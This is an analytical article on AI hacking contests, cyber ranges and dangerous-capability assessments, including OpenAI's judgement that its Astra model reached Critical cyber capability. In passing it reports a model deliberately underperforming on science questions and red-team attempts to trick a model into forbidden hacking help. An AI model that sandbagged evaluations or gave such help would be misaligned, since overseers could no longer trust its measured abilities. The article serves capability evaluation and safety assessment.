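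The leaderboard is also a poor ranking of skill. Competitors earn reputation for accepted reports, which favours anyone who can test hundreds of companies at once. An expert who spends a month on one very difficult flaw may rank below a program that finds fifty ordinary ones. Human competitors' ranks also depend on which targets they choose and how many hours they work. The accepted reports are still good evidence that the system could find real flaws in live services in mid-2025, because the owners of those services had a reason to reject bad reports.

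For any result on real products, it helps to ask separately whether a person or the AI chose the target, found the flaw, wrote the exploit and discarded the false alarms, because "AI-assisted" could describe a system that did all four or one that only edited the report.

### People with agents against people without

Hack The Box, which sells hacking practice and training, gave AI-augmented and human-only teams the same 36 challenges at its NeuroGrid contest in November 2025. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the AI-augmented teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate overall and 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best AI-augmented teams also worked three to four times faster. However, one human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-augmented team solved 32.

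The teams chose their own side, so the results don't show that AI makes a team about three times as good. A similar gap could appear even if agents were useless. Suppose that committed teams solve 16 challenges and casual ones solve two before losing interest. Setting up an agent takes some effort, so suppose also that every team on the AI side is committed, compared with a fifth of the human teams. The AI side would then average 16 solves and the human side 4.8, a ratio of 3.3.

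Under those assumptions the gap should disappear among the best teams, but it only shrank. Agents may help experts, or the strongest people on the AI side may have been better hackers to begin with. The human team's perfect score is also inconclusive, because if the human field was much larger, it had more chances to include one exceptional team.

The 2026 event, called the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, has the same problem. Agents had accounts on 17 of the top 25 teams (68%) and 16 of the next 75 (21%). Agents may have helped those teams rank higher, or good teams may be quicker to adopt new tools. The 93 agent accounts were 2.7% of all accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags, but an account shows only who submitted a flag. A person may have done most of the work behind an agent's flag, and anyone could have asked a chatbot for help without registering an agent.

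Comparing years doesn't solve this, because the challenges, the entrants and their preparation all changed between 2024 and 2026. Over that period, the median solve moved from 26 hours into the contest to 13.8 hours, and the number of teams that finished every challenge rose from two to 15. Hack The Box accepts that its findings "do not establish that AI caused teams to perform better" (quoted in Woollacott, 2026, *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*).

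A better experiment would recruit teams willing to use an agent and randomly choose which teams get one. Each team could also do half of the challenges with the agent and half without, in random order, which would remove most of the effect of skill differences between teams. Hack The Box already has the challenges and the players, so the main obstacle would be persuading people to compete without the agent on some or all of the challenges.

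RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* compares AI systems on the same challenges, so it is better evidence of change over time than a comparison between two contests with different tasks. In its study with human participants, both novices and more technical people found the harder challenges very difficult, even with eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025. RAND later found that people without security expertise could solve all of them with newer agents. However, the chatbots and agents differed in their tools as well as their models.

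Rank among human teams also depends on who enters. Anthropic reports that Claude came 297th of 10,460 teams in the 2025 PicoCTF, a contest aimed at high-school students, which put it in the top 3%. Only 6,533 of those teams solved anything, and among them Claude was in the top 5%. In the first of the two Palisade contests, Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges but came 30th of 161 because so many teams had nearly perfect scores. Neither rank can be converted into a general level of human skill.

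### When the target fights back

Anthropic also entered Claude in college defence contests where the organisers attack the teams' networks live, but most research with opponents that respond has pitted AI agents against each other.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) ran agents in 23 attack-defence contests. The defenders' apparent advantage depended on what counted as a successful defence. Defenders patched successfully 54.3% of the time, while attackers gained access 28.3% of the time. The defenders' rate fell to 23.9% when they also had to keep the service running, and to 15.2% when they had to prevent every intrusion as well. The remaining difference was not statistically significant, but the percentages correspond to only 46 attempts on each side, too few to show that attack and defence were equally easy.

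*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) found a similar drop between formats. Models scored around 70% on tests of security knowledge but 20% to 40% in attack-defence contests, where the choice of model and tools could change performance by a factor of 2.6. Its 20-minute direct matches between models ended in ties on most machines. A tie in which neither side managed an attack provides little information about which model is better.

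CyberArena, a research project published in October 2026, is a much larger test. *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that 12 combinations of model and agent software played 466 valid matches on 40 challenges. The researchers took 14 challenges from past attack-defence contests and 26 from published flaws in open-source software.

A match has three rounds of 20 minutes. Both agents run the same flawed service, and each attacks the other's copy while trying to repair its own. Each round brings new targets and cancels the old flags, but repairs stay in place, so an attack that worked in the first round may fail in the second. An agent can rewrite its service's code or restart the service, but it loses points if normal functions stop working. The score gives equal weight to capturing flags, protecting flags and keeping the service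 available.

Before the matches, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 two tries at each of 40 challenges, with no defender. All three models solved the same 30. In the third round of matches on those 30 challenges, they captured flags only 52%, 37% and 35% of the time, respectively.

Defenders do not account for the whole drop from 100%. The researchers chose the 30 challenges because all three models had solved them within two tries, so some of those successes were probably lucky. A model with a 70% chance on each try would solve a challenge within two tries 91% of the time. In a match, a model also has only 20 minutes per round, faces new targets and has to defend its own service at the same time. There is no comparison match against an idle opponent under the same rules. The difference between the capture rates against idle and real opponents would show how much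 the defence mattered.

An idle entrant would also be a useful baseline for the total score, as it was in 2016. It would capture no flags but would normally keep its service available, which earns a third of the points. It would score about 40 out of 100 if rivals captured its flag in four fifths of the rounds, and about 50 if they did so in half. The weakest real combination scored 56.3, and GPT-5.6 Sol, in first place, scored 78.6. Assuming these scores are all on the same 100-point scale, the real range of performance is narrower than it appears on a scale starting at zero.

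Live matches test skills that solo tasks leave out, such as patching quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol installed its first patch after a median of 2.3 minutes, compared with 3.9 to 12.3 minutes for the other models. In one match, it took Claude Opus 4.8's flag after 0.7 minutes and patched its own service half a minute later. Claude had independently found the same flaw and two variants of it, but it held all three repairs and installed them together after 18.9 minutes. Claude might have won if the match had tested only the ability to find flaws.

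Another advantage of CyberArena over the DARPA finals is that it runs many matches. GPT-5.6 Sol finished ahead of Claude Opus 5, but the difference was not significant, and a second statistical method reversed their order. In their eight direct matches, Claude won three, lost two and drew three. Many matches can reveal such a tie, whereas a single final would have named one of them the winner. The matches were also cheap. Claude Opus 5 was the most expensive entrant, at $30.60 a match. If both sides had cost that much in all 466 matches, the total for model use would have been about $28,500, or 8% of what the seven teams spent in the 2025 final.

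The capture rates still don't transfer directly to real networks. CyberArena's defenders can change the code and restart a service immediately, while a hospital may need weeks to test and install a patch. Real attackers also have more than 20 minutes. Both differences often make attacks harder in the matches than on real networks. Other conditions make them easier, since the agents know where the target is and that it has a flaw, and the published flaws may have been in the models' training data.

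Opponents that improve along with the attackers could keep such tests useful for longer. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, warn that models are close to the maximum score on separate capture-the-flag tasks and that unchanging simulated networks are becoming easier for them to beat. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since beaten the hardest such network built by AISI. But a score against other models measures only relative skill. If every model became twice as good at attack and defence, the ranking could stay the same while the danger to an unpatched hospital increased.

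### Choosing a format

| Format | Realism | Repeatability | Known answers | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws in real projects (AI Cyber Challenge) | Real code, but mostly invented flaws and no opponent | Possible with saved systems, but expensive | Yes, for the planted flaws | Planted flaws must stay out of released software |
| Attacks on current products (Pwn2Own, Zeroday Cloud) | Full exploits against products in use | Poor, because vendors repair the flaws | No | Working exploits exist before the repair |
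| Bug-bounty leaderboards (HackerOne) | Live services, with their owners as judges | Poor, because services and entrants keep changing | No | Tests can disrupt services that people are using |
| Contests with human teams (Hack The Box) | Purpose-built tasks, with a changing human field | Tasks are reusable until solutions spread | Yes | Low if the tasks are isolated |
| Matches between agents (CyberArena) | Past flaws with an active opponent | Good and fairly cheap | Yes, for the intended flaws | Agents must not escape the test network |

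Real targets are worth using, despite their drawbacks, when the question is whether a system can produce a working exploit at all. An evaluator who wants to measure a success rate or rank systems fairly will usually have to give up some realism.

Evaluators can recover part of that realism after a contest on current products. Once the vendors have fixed the flaws and the details are public, evaluators can install the old versions on an isolated network and run several systems against them many times. The prize-winning exploits prove that each target is breakable, and the vendors' fixes help show whether a system used the same flaw or found another. For each new generation of models, evaluators would need a newer set of products with known flaws, whose details were published after the models' training data ends.

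## Follow the systems after the contest

The direct way to test whether a contest predicts real performance is to see how its systems do at real work afterwards. The cyber contests are few and recent, so it helps to start with DARPA's contests for driverless vehicles and air combat. The later results are largely known for driverless vehicles.

### Vehicles and fighter jets

In March 2004, fifteen driverless vehicles set out on a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert, and the best covered less than eight miles. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, though an observer of the first contest could reasonably have concluded that the technology was many years away. In November 2007, six of eleven finalists finished a 60-mile course on a closed air base, where they had to obey traffic rules and share the streets with other cars.

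The success of 2007 made driverless vehicles look closer than they were, just as the failure of 2004 had made them look further off. Google began its driverless-car project in 2009, but its successor, Waymo, did not open a service with nobody at the wheel to the general public until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. Congress had set a goal in 2000 that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015, and the military fell far short of it. The contest results were a better guide to who would build the technology. Google's project started with leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams, which had taken the top two places in both 2005 and 2007.

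In August 2020, DARPA held the last round of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against each other. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position and motion, which a pilot in a real aircraft has to judge by eye and from imperfect sensors. The program also scored by flying straight at the pilot and firing at close range, a move that Air Force training rules forbid.

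AI programs first flew a real jet, a modified F-16 called the X-62A, in December 2022. In September 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but didn't have to take over. This took 21 test flights and changes to more than 100,000 lines of software. DARPA and the Air Force did not say who won. About three years after the trials, AI programs could dogfight safely in a real aircraft, but the public record doesn't show whether they could still beat a good pilot without the simulator's perfect information.

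### Mayhem against human teams

The first test of Mayhem after it won the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge came within a day. The organisers of the DEF CON capture-the-flag contest invited it to play against 14 of the world's best human teams. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, said that any finish except last place "would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016).

Mayhem finished last with 72,047 points. The team just above it scored 73,368, and the winner, PPP, a team with close ties to Mayhem's builders, scored 113,555, according to the organisers' final table (Legitimate Business Syndicate, 2016). Brumley points out that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. Mayhem's score was 63% of the winner's, but that means little unless we know what an idle team would have scored, because the organisers had modelled the game on the Cyber Grand Challenge, where an idle machine would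 have beaten most of the finalists.

Mayhem also received faulty data. Each team was given a record of the network traffic reaching its services, which is valuable because it contains rivals' attacks. In ForAllSecure's *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, members of both teams recall that the record had the sender and receiver swapped. DARPA had been so worried about leaks that the DEF CON organisers had to write their own version of its contest software, and they had little chance to test it with Mayhem. PPP's human players noticed the swap and reversed it. Mayhem couldn't interpret the traffic until Alex Rebert, one of its builders, spent much of a night fixing the problem. It then found a few more crashes.

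This makes the result hard to use as evidence for or against Mayhem's autonomous ability. The swapped data lowered Mayhem's score for a reason unrelated to finding flaws, and Rebert's repair means a fully autonomous system didn't earn the score. The episode is still good evidence about reliability outside the original contest, because a small departure from the specification disabled part of the system. The tasks had also changed. One person who worked on both teams remembered roughly a hundred mostly easy or medium programs in DARPA's final and about a dozen very hard ones at DEF CON.

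Mayhem did have some impressive moments. PPP had found a flaw that let an attacker write a single zero byte in the wrong place, and its players thought the flaw would be very awkward to exploit. While one of them was still working on an exploit for it, Mayhem used a working one against PPP. Human teams also copied some of Mayhem's patches, partly because they trusted it not to have hidden a back door in them.

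Shellphish, whose Mechanical Phish had come third in DARPA's final, brought its system along to help its human players and finished tenth. Rebert noted that with such hybrid teams, nobody can tell whether the people or the system deserves the credit.

### What became of the 2016 systems

About a year after the contest, Mayhem's maker, ForAllSecure, won a two-year, seven-figure Pentagon contract to look for flaws in military systems, including Navy ships and aircraft. According to CyberScoop's *The tech behind the DARPA Grand Challenge winner will now be used*, the contract listed only defensive uses, and Brumley expected Mayhem to work on Microsoft Windows soon.

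Simonite's *This bot hunts software bugs for the Pentagon* describes the product as of June 2020. It still worked only on programs for Linux-based systems, and Brumley had set aside its ability to attack, but it was finding flaws in real software. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had made the product a standard part of its security tools after it produced images that crashed a photo-resizing program. In a trial for the Pentagon, it took minutes to find a flaw in a passenger plane's control software, and the manufacturer confirmed and fixed the flaw.

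Simonite also reported a new $45 million contract to spread Mayhem across the US military. ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense* calls this a "ceiling contract," so $45 million was the most the military could spend under it, and actual spending may have been far lower. In November 2025 the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd bought ForAllSecure, by then renamed Mayhem Security, for an undisclosed price. Mayhem Security had 11 employees and had raised at least $36 million, according to CyberScoop's *Bugcrowd acquires Mayhem Security to advance AI-powered security testing*. Mayhem did well for a research prototype, but it fell far short of the revolution in cyber defence that DARPA had wanted to start.

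It is also unclear how much the contest added to what people could already have known. Brumley describes a study, apparently from before the contest, in which Mayhem tested 37,391 programs from Debian Linux. It found 13,875 new bugs at an average cost of 28 cents each and produced 250 exploits that would let an attacker run commands. These results were much more relevant than a win on DECREE to whether Mayhem would find flaws in ordinary Linux programs.

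Among the other systems, Mechanical Phish remained in use mainly through angr, the program-analysis toolkit at its core. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanical Phish*, credit the contest with making angr far faster and more reliable, and report that research groups and companies around the world had since built on it. Goodman and Dinaburg (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne*, report that Cyberdyne, the system Trail of Bits built for the contest, competed in every round, although the Trail of Bits team had not qualified for the final. They also report that the company later adapted Cyberdyne for commercial code audits.

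Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, all members of the Shellphish team or its collaborators, nevertheless doubted that the 2016 prototypes were ready. They predicted that the prototypes would do as badly on "truly real-world software" as the vehicles from the first desert race would have done in a city. One reason was that DECREE offered programs only seven system calls (requests to the operating system, such as to send data), while Linux has more than 300. A tool that uses symbolic execution needs a model of what each call does, so it would need many more models to work on Linux.

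Their judgement has held up fairly well. By 2020, Mayhem could handle many Linux programs, but only after years of further work. Ruoyu Wang, another member of the Shellphish team, told Simonite that automatic tools still couldn't help much with complex internet services, and that many of the hard problems were "nowhere close to being solved."

### The first months after the AI Cyber Challenge

Officials had higher hopes in 2025. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast released the month after the award ceremony, Kathleen Fisher, who headed the office that ran the contest, said people could download the finalists' systems and start repairing their software "today." Jennifer Roberts of DARPA's health counterpart hoped the technology would help make ransomware attacks across hospitals "a thing of the past."

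To encourage real use, the sponsors set aside another $1.4 million, from which each of the seven finalists could earn up to $200,000 in steps of $10,000. The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025) reported that the money would go to teams that showed they had deployed their technology in critical infrastructure projects. The condition seems to have been looser in practice, since Cybersecurity Dive describes payments for finding and fixing flaws in important software, with a limit of $10,000 per project. A repair to the database engine SQLite could qualify, and may well protect thousands of hospitals, without any hospital running one of the systems.

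By the end of the programme in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and Redis, and earned $830,000. That is exactly $10,000 per flaw. Since no team could earn more than $10,000 from one project, the most likely explanation is that DARPA counted one flaw for each payment. If so, 83 is a lower bound, because a team that found five flaws in the same project would have added only one to the total. At least five of the seven teams must have earned something, since four could have earned no more than $800,000 between them.

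The same seven systems had found 25 real flaws during the six days of the final. At that pace they would have reached 83 in about three weeks, but the programme took about seven months. The two periods aren't equivalent, because the organisers chose and prepared the targets for the final, while the later prizes required teams to propose projects and work with their maintainers. The slower pace suggests that the speed of finding flaws was no longer the main constraint.

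According to Cybersecurity Dive, the systems also needed changes so they could find real flaws instead of planted ones, write reports that people could read, and accept a wider range of inputs. The clearest success in health care so far came from an entirely new system, which Trail of Bits built for medical devices because their software usually comes as binary code and the 2025 contest had supplied source code. The company is using it in a project with the US Department of Health and Human Services, and Michael Brown of Trail of Bits says the project has already fixed many flaws.

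Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the technology. DARPA has briefed industry councils and introduced teams to possible users, but Tyler Nighswander of Theori said his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" infrastructure organisations. Some companies didn't understand how the systems would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were sufficient, and others were interested but couldn't get permission. A contest can't measure these obstacles, and a better score wouldn't have removed most of them.

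### Running the winner somewhere else

Fisher's "today" was true of only some systems. Trail of Bits had already released a version of Buttercup that ran on a laptop. Team Atlanta's winning system, ATLANTIS, needed more than 20 virtual machines in Microsoft's cloud and 42 tebibytes of storage, and it relied on a contest environment that the organisers had since shut down.

*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of all seven finalists' systems and concluded that they remained "largely unusable outside their original teams" more than half a year after the contest. That is somewhat too harsh, since the paper also reports that three teams had released standalone versions and a fourth had published instructions for running its system locally. But none of the seven let a user take out one part, such as the patching agent, and combine it with part of another team's system.

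OSS-CRS is a shared framework intended to fix this. It handles tasks that every team had programmed separately, such as starting the tools, limiting their spending on language models and testing patches. Most of its authors work at Georgia Tech, the home of Team Atlanta. They first moved three of ATLANTIS's bug-finding components into the framework, which took a little over eight person-days. They left out some auxiliary parts but kept the main methods nearly unchanged. Someone who had not worked alongside Team Atlanta would probably have needed longer.

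They then ran the components on eight open-source projects, using one machine, with a limit of 24 hours per project and $50 in language model fees per run. The components found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. By the time of the paper, maintainers had fixed three bugs and confirmed a fourth, and the other six awaited a response. If each project had one run, the model fees came to at most $400, or $40 per bug. This excludes the cost of computing and of the people who moved the system and reviewed the patches.

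This small experiment is some of the best evidence that a contest system can do useful work elsewhere, because so little of the system had changed. According to the paper, the projects weren't chosen for their expected number of bugs. However, the experiment lacks a baseline. The framework includes an ordinary fuzzer, but the paper doesn't report how many of the ten bugs it would have found on the same machine in the same time. The fuzzer is unlikely to have found all ten, since some of the projects had already been fuzzed for years, but others had only recently joined Google's OSS-Fuzz service.

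*From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) announced that OSS-CRS became a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in April 2026. OpenSSF now also hosts FuzzingBrain, the fourth-placed team's system, and has set up a group to work on such tools. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests plan from the start for systems to be used afterwards, for example by adding a track with tight resource limits for developers who have one computer and little money.

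### Did the ranking predict later results?

Three of the seven finalists have counts that can be set beside their places in the final.

| Team | Place in 2025 | Later count | Confirmed or repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 1st | 10 bugs in 8 projects, from the OSS-CRS experiment | 3 fixed, 1 more confirmed |
| Trail of Bits | 2nd | 2,036 potential bugs reported, with 70 codebases under review | 466 fixes merged |
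| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 4th | 62 flaws in 26 projects | 43 confirmed, 36 fixed |

The winner comes last on these counts, but they measure very different things. Team Atlanta's count comes from one cheap experiment and leaves out flaws the team found in other software, such as the U-Boot boot loader. FuzzingBrain counts only the projects in which the team found flaws, and the team may have searched others without success, whereas Chin and colleagues counted every project they tried.

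The figures from Trail of Bits need the most care. The 1,357 bugs that the page lists as "reported + confirmed" must include reports that nobody had yet confirmed and some that somebody had closed, because that number, the 213 bugs with fixes still awaiting acceptance and the 466 with merged fixes add up to exactly 2,036. The 466 merged fixes are the safest number to quote.

The evidence for the other teams is anecdotal. Theori, which placed third, later won the Zeroday Cloud contest, and Cybersecurity Dive credits its tool with finding flaws in Python, Linux and the core of Apple's operating systems. The sixth-placed team, 42-b3yond-6ug, found flaws in the Linux kernel that could have let attackers cripple devices used in critical infrastructure. That is more consistent with the number of flaws it proved in the final, which was the second highest, than with its official rank, which a submission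 bug had lowered.

This evidence is far too limited to show whether a higher rank led to more real flaws found. Andrew Carney, who ran the contest, said the scoreboard accurately reflected performance in the contest but was "not an accurate representation" of what the teams could do.

Comparing the two cyber contests is no more encouraging. Shellphish came third in 2016 and fifth in 2025, while Trail of Bits missed the 2016 final and came second in 2025. Nighswander was on the winning team in 2016 and on Theori's third-placed team in 2025. As with the vehicles, the same people repeatedly placed near the top, so the results may be better evidence about who is good at building such systems than about any particular system.

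### The system, the model or the people

A flaw a finalist reports in 2026 may have little to do with the system it entered in 2025. The first bugs Trail of Bits lists are in go-jose, a Go library that accepted cryptographic signatures or keys it should have rejected. The contest covered only C and Java, and Buttercup looked for inputs that made a program fail. A newer tool or a heavily altered Buttercup probably found these bugs, though Trail of Bits doesn't say which on its page.

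Newer language models make a large difference even without a contest system. The best general-purpose coding agents of February 2026 correctly repaired about a third more of the contest's planted flaws than Claude Code had with a 2025 model. The finalists say their tools still have a cost advantage. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 or more on Claude and get little for it. He has an interest in saying so, and the article includes no comparison on the same code.

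Accepted fixes also depend on people, who choose the projects, discard bad reports and persuade maintainers to accept repairs. Chin and colleagues reviewed every patch by hand before sending it. A team with more staff, or better contacts among maintainers, could get more fixes accepted with the same system.

There is also no control group. Google and Microsoft were using AI to find flaws during the same period, and many of the finalists would probably have worked on the problem without a prize. Four contests are too few for a statistical test, and successes are much easier to find than failures. ForAllSecure has publicly told the story of the plane, but it had no reason to publicise customers who tried Mayhem and gave up. A finalist whose system found nothing after August 2025 would be unlikely to have announced it.

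A direct test would now be fairly cheap. An evaluator could choose 30 open-source projects at random and give each of the seven archived systems the same machine, time and budget. The first run would use language models from mid-2025, if they are still available, to see whether the systems rank much as they did in the final. A second would use current models. The evaluator would also run an ordinary fuzzer and a general coding agent with the same current model, and send the findings to maintainers without saying which system produced them. If the coding agent did as well as the contest systems, recent finds would be mostly due to the model. Chin and colleagues have started much of this work by moving other finalists' systems into their framework and building a benchmark for them.

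## Use the results in a dangerous-capability assessment

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether the model could help cause severe harm, and some governments run their own tests for the same purpose. A contest result can inform such a dangerous-capability assessment, but other evidence usually matters more.

The leading AI companies have published frameworks that explain how they make this judgement. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual steps: the company names the risks that worry it, sets a capability threshold for each, tests whether a model has reached the threshold, and adds safeguards if it has.

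### Three developers' thresholds

OpenAI rates cyber capability as High or, above that, Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
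- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a novel attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

A hardened target has extra protections, such as the shuffled memory layout that makes the overflow in the name-reading program difficult to exploit.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also applies to Google DeepMind, sets its cyber threshold at the point where a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale," compared with a world without generative AI. Google also sets alert thresholds to warn it that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. It acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

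The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no cyber threshold. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and automated research. Anthropic describes the policy as one part of its approach to safety, so it may still limit hacking in other ways. The policy also doesn't specify which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It calls for a strong argument that the risk is under control, though Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument.

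The same contest result can therefore matter a lot to one company and little to another. If an autonomous system won a contest by writing exploits for a dozen current browsers and servers, that would be direct evidence that it meets OpenAI's first condition. Google would also have to consider who would use the exploits and how much harm they would add, since an intelligence agency that already buys exploits gains less than a criminal gang that can't afford them. The result would cross no formal threshold in Anthropic's policy.

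### How OpenAI judged Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model then in development and later released as GPT-6 Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, including during training.

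"Cannot rule out" is a much lower bar than "has demonstrated," and the reason for using it is that unnecessary precautions would do much less harm than releasing a Critical model without them. Suppose precautions cost $50 million, and releasing a Critical model without them would cause $1 billion of damage on average. The precautions are worth taking if there is more than a 5% chance that the model is Critical. OpenAI hasn't published a calculation like this, but the logic explains why a developer might tighten safeguards on weak evidence and demand strong evidence before relaxing them.

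By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it discovered and used two zero-days in the process. In expert-led tests, Astra also took over a computer through a file opened in a hardened browser, and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

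This is strong evidence that Astra can write exploits, but deciding whether it meets the threshold takes some judgement. The threshold covers "many" critical systems, whereas the announcement describes expert tests on one browser and one operating system. The announcement also loosens "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step," and it doesn't explain how much the experts guided the model. Treating Astra as Critical was still reasonable, given the consequences of being wrong. The evidence OpenAI described did not include any prize competitions.

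The security company Irregular, which tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, found less capability. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found a zero-day in a widely used database and wrote an exploit that let it run commands on the server. But neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra's browser exploit in these tests worked with the sandbox switched off, which removed the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer.

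OpenAI's experts did see Astra escape a browser's sandbox. They may have chosen easier targets than Irregular did or spent longer on each one, but we can't tell which from the two published accounts. If OpenAI's result is sound, it shows that Astra can escape a browser's sandbox, and Irregular's failures mainly suggest that it can't do so reliably. Astra's score of zero on Irregular's Elite challenges is also hard to interpret, because Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty and the predictions were poor. Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges but only 30% of the Medium ones.

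### Why a win counts for more than a loss

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can break into a certain kind of network. If it can, it succeeds in 30% of attempts. If it can't, there is a 1% chance that a faulty test records a success. One recorded success raises the assessor's estimate from 50% to 97%, while one failure lowers it only to 41%.

Ten failures would lower the estimate to 3% if the attempts were independent, but a single fault can make them all fail. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that something in the test, such as a broken tool, makes success impossible. The estimate is then still 19% after ten failures, far above the 5% at which the precautions become worthwhile, and it is still 19% after twenty. The assessor can lower it further only by finding out why the attempts failed.

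Refusals are one common reason a contest team that builds on the public version of a model could do badly, even if the model has the skill. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high-risk. Assessors often work with a version that has its safeguards switched off.

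Small token budgets also lead assessments to underestimate ability. AISI normally limits a model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on each of its shorter cyber tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that with this limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest of these tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth every time.

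The cause of a failure is sometimes unclear. In a simulated attack on a company, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for eleven steps and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that such a stall could mean the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan. A model might also deliberately underperform, as o3 did on science questions.

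Engineering faults and absent entrants make a loss in a contest even harder to interpret. Google similarly says that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company does in its own risk tests.

Wins can be false too, but they are easier to check than failures. A successful attack produces an exploit that others can rerun, along with a record of what the model did. After a failed attempt there is only the record, which may not show what went wrong.

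### The UK's ranges

AISI tests whole attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The Last Ones, the first range that a model completed, has about 20 machines and requires an attacker to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, but with so few attempts the improvement could easily be luck.

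The second range, Cooling Tower, shows that a failure can be weak evidence of inability. The range focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking operational technology, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The later version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

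Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-defended company's network. They had no active defenders or defensive tools. A model started with access to the network and wasn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against better defences.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network has stronger security and no route planted for an attacker.

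| Range | Results | What made it easier than a well-defended company |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, later version 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 | Planted route, no defenders or defensive tools, no penalty for alarms |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview failed, later version 3 of 10 | No defenders or defensive tools, no penalty for alarms |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-5.6 Sol none | No security team on watch, and extra access by mistake |

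*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 to solve Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for its success rate. Every run attacked the same network, so that rate applies only to that network.

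Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the limits of the test. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but nobody watching for attacks. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. A configuration mistake gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so the result is better evidence that they can move through a network than that they can get into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately.

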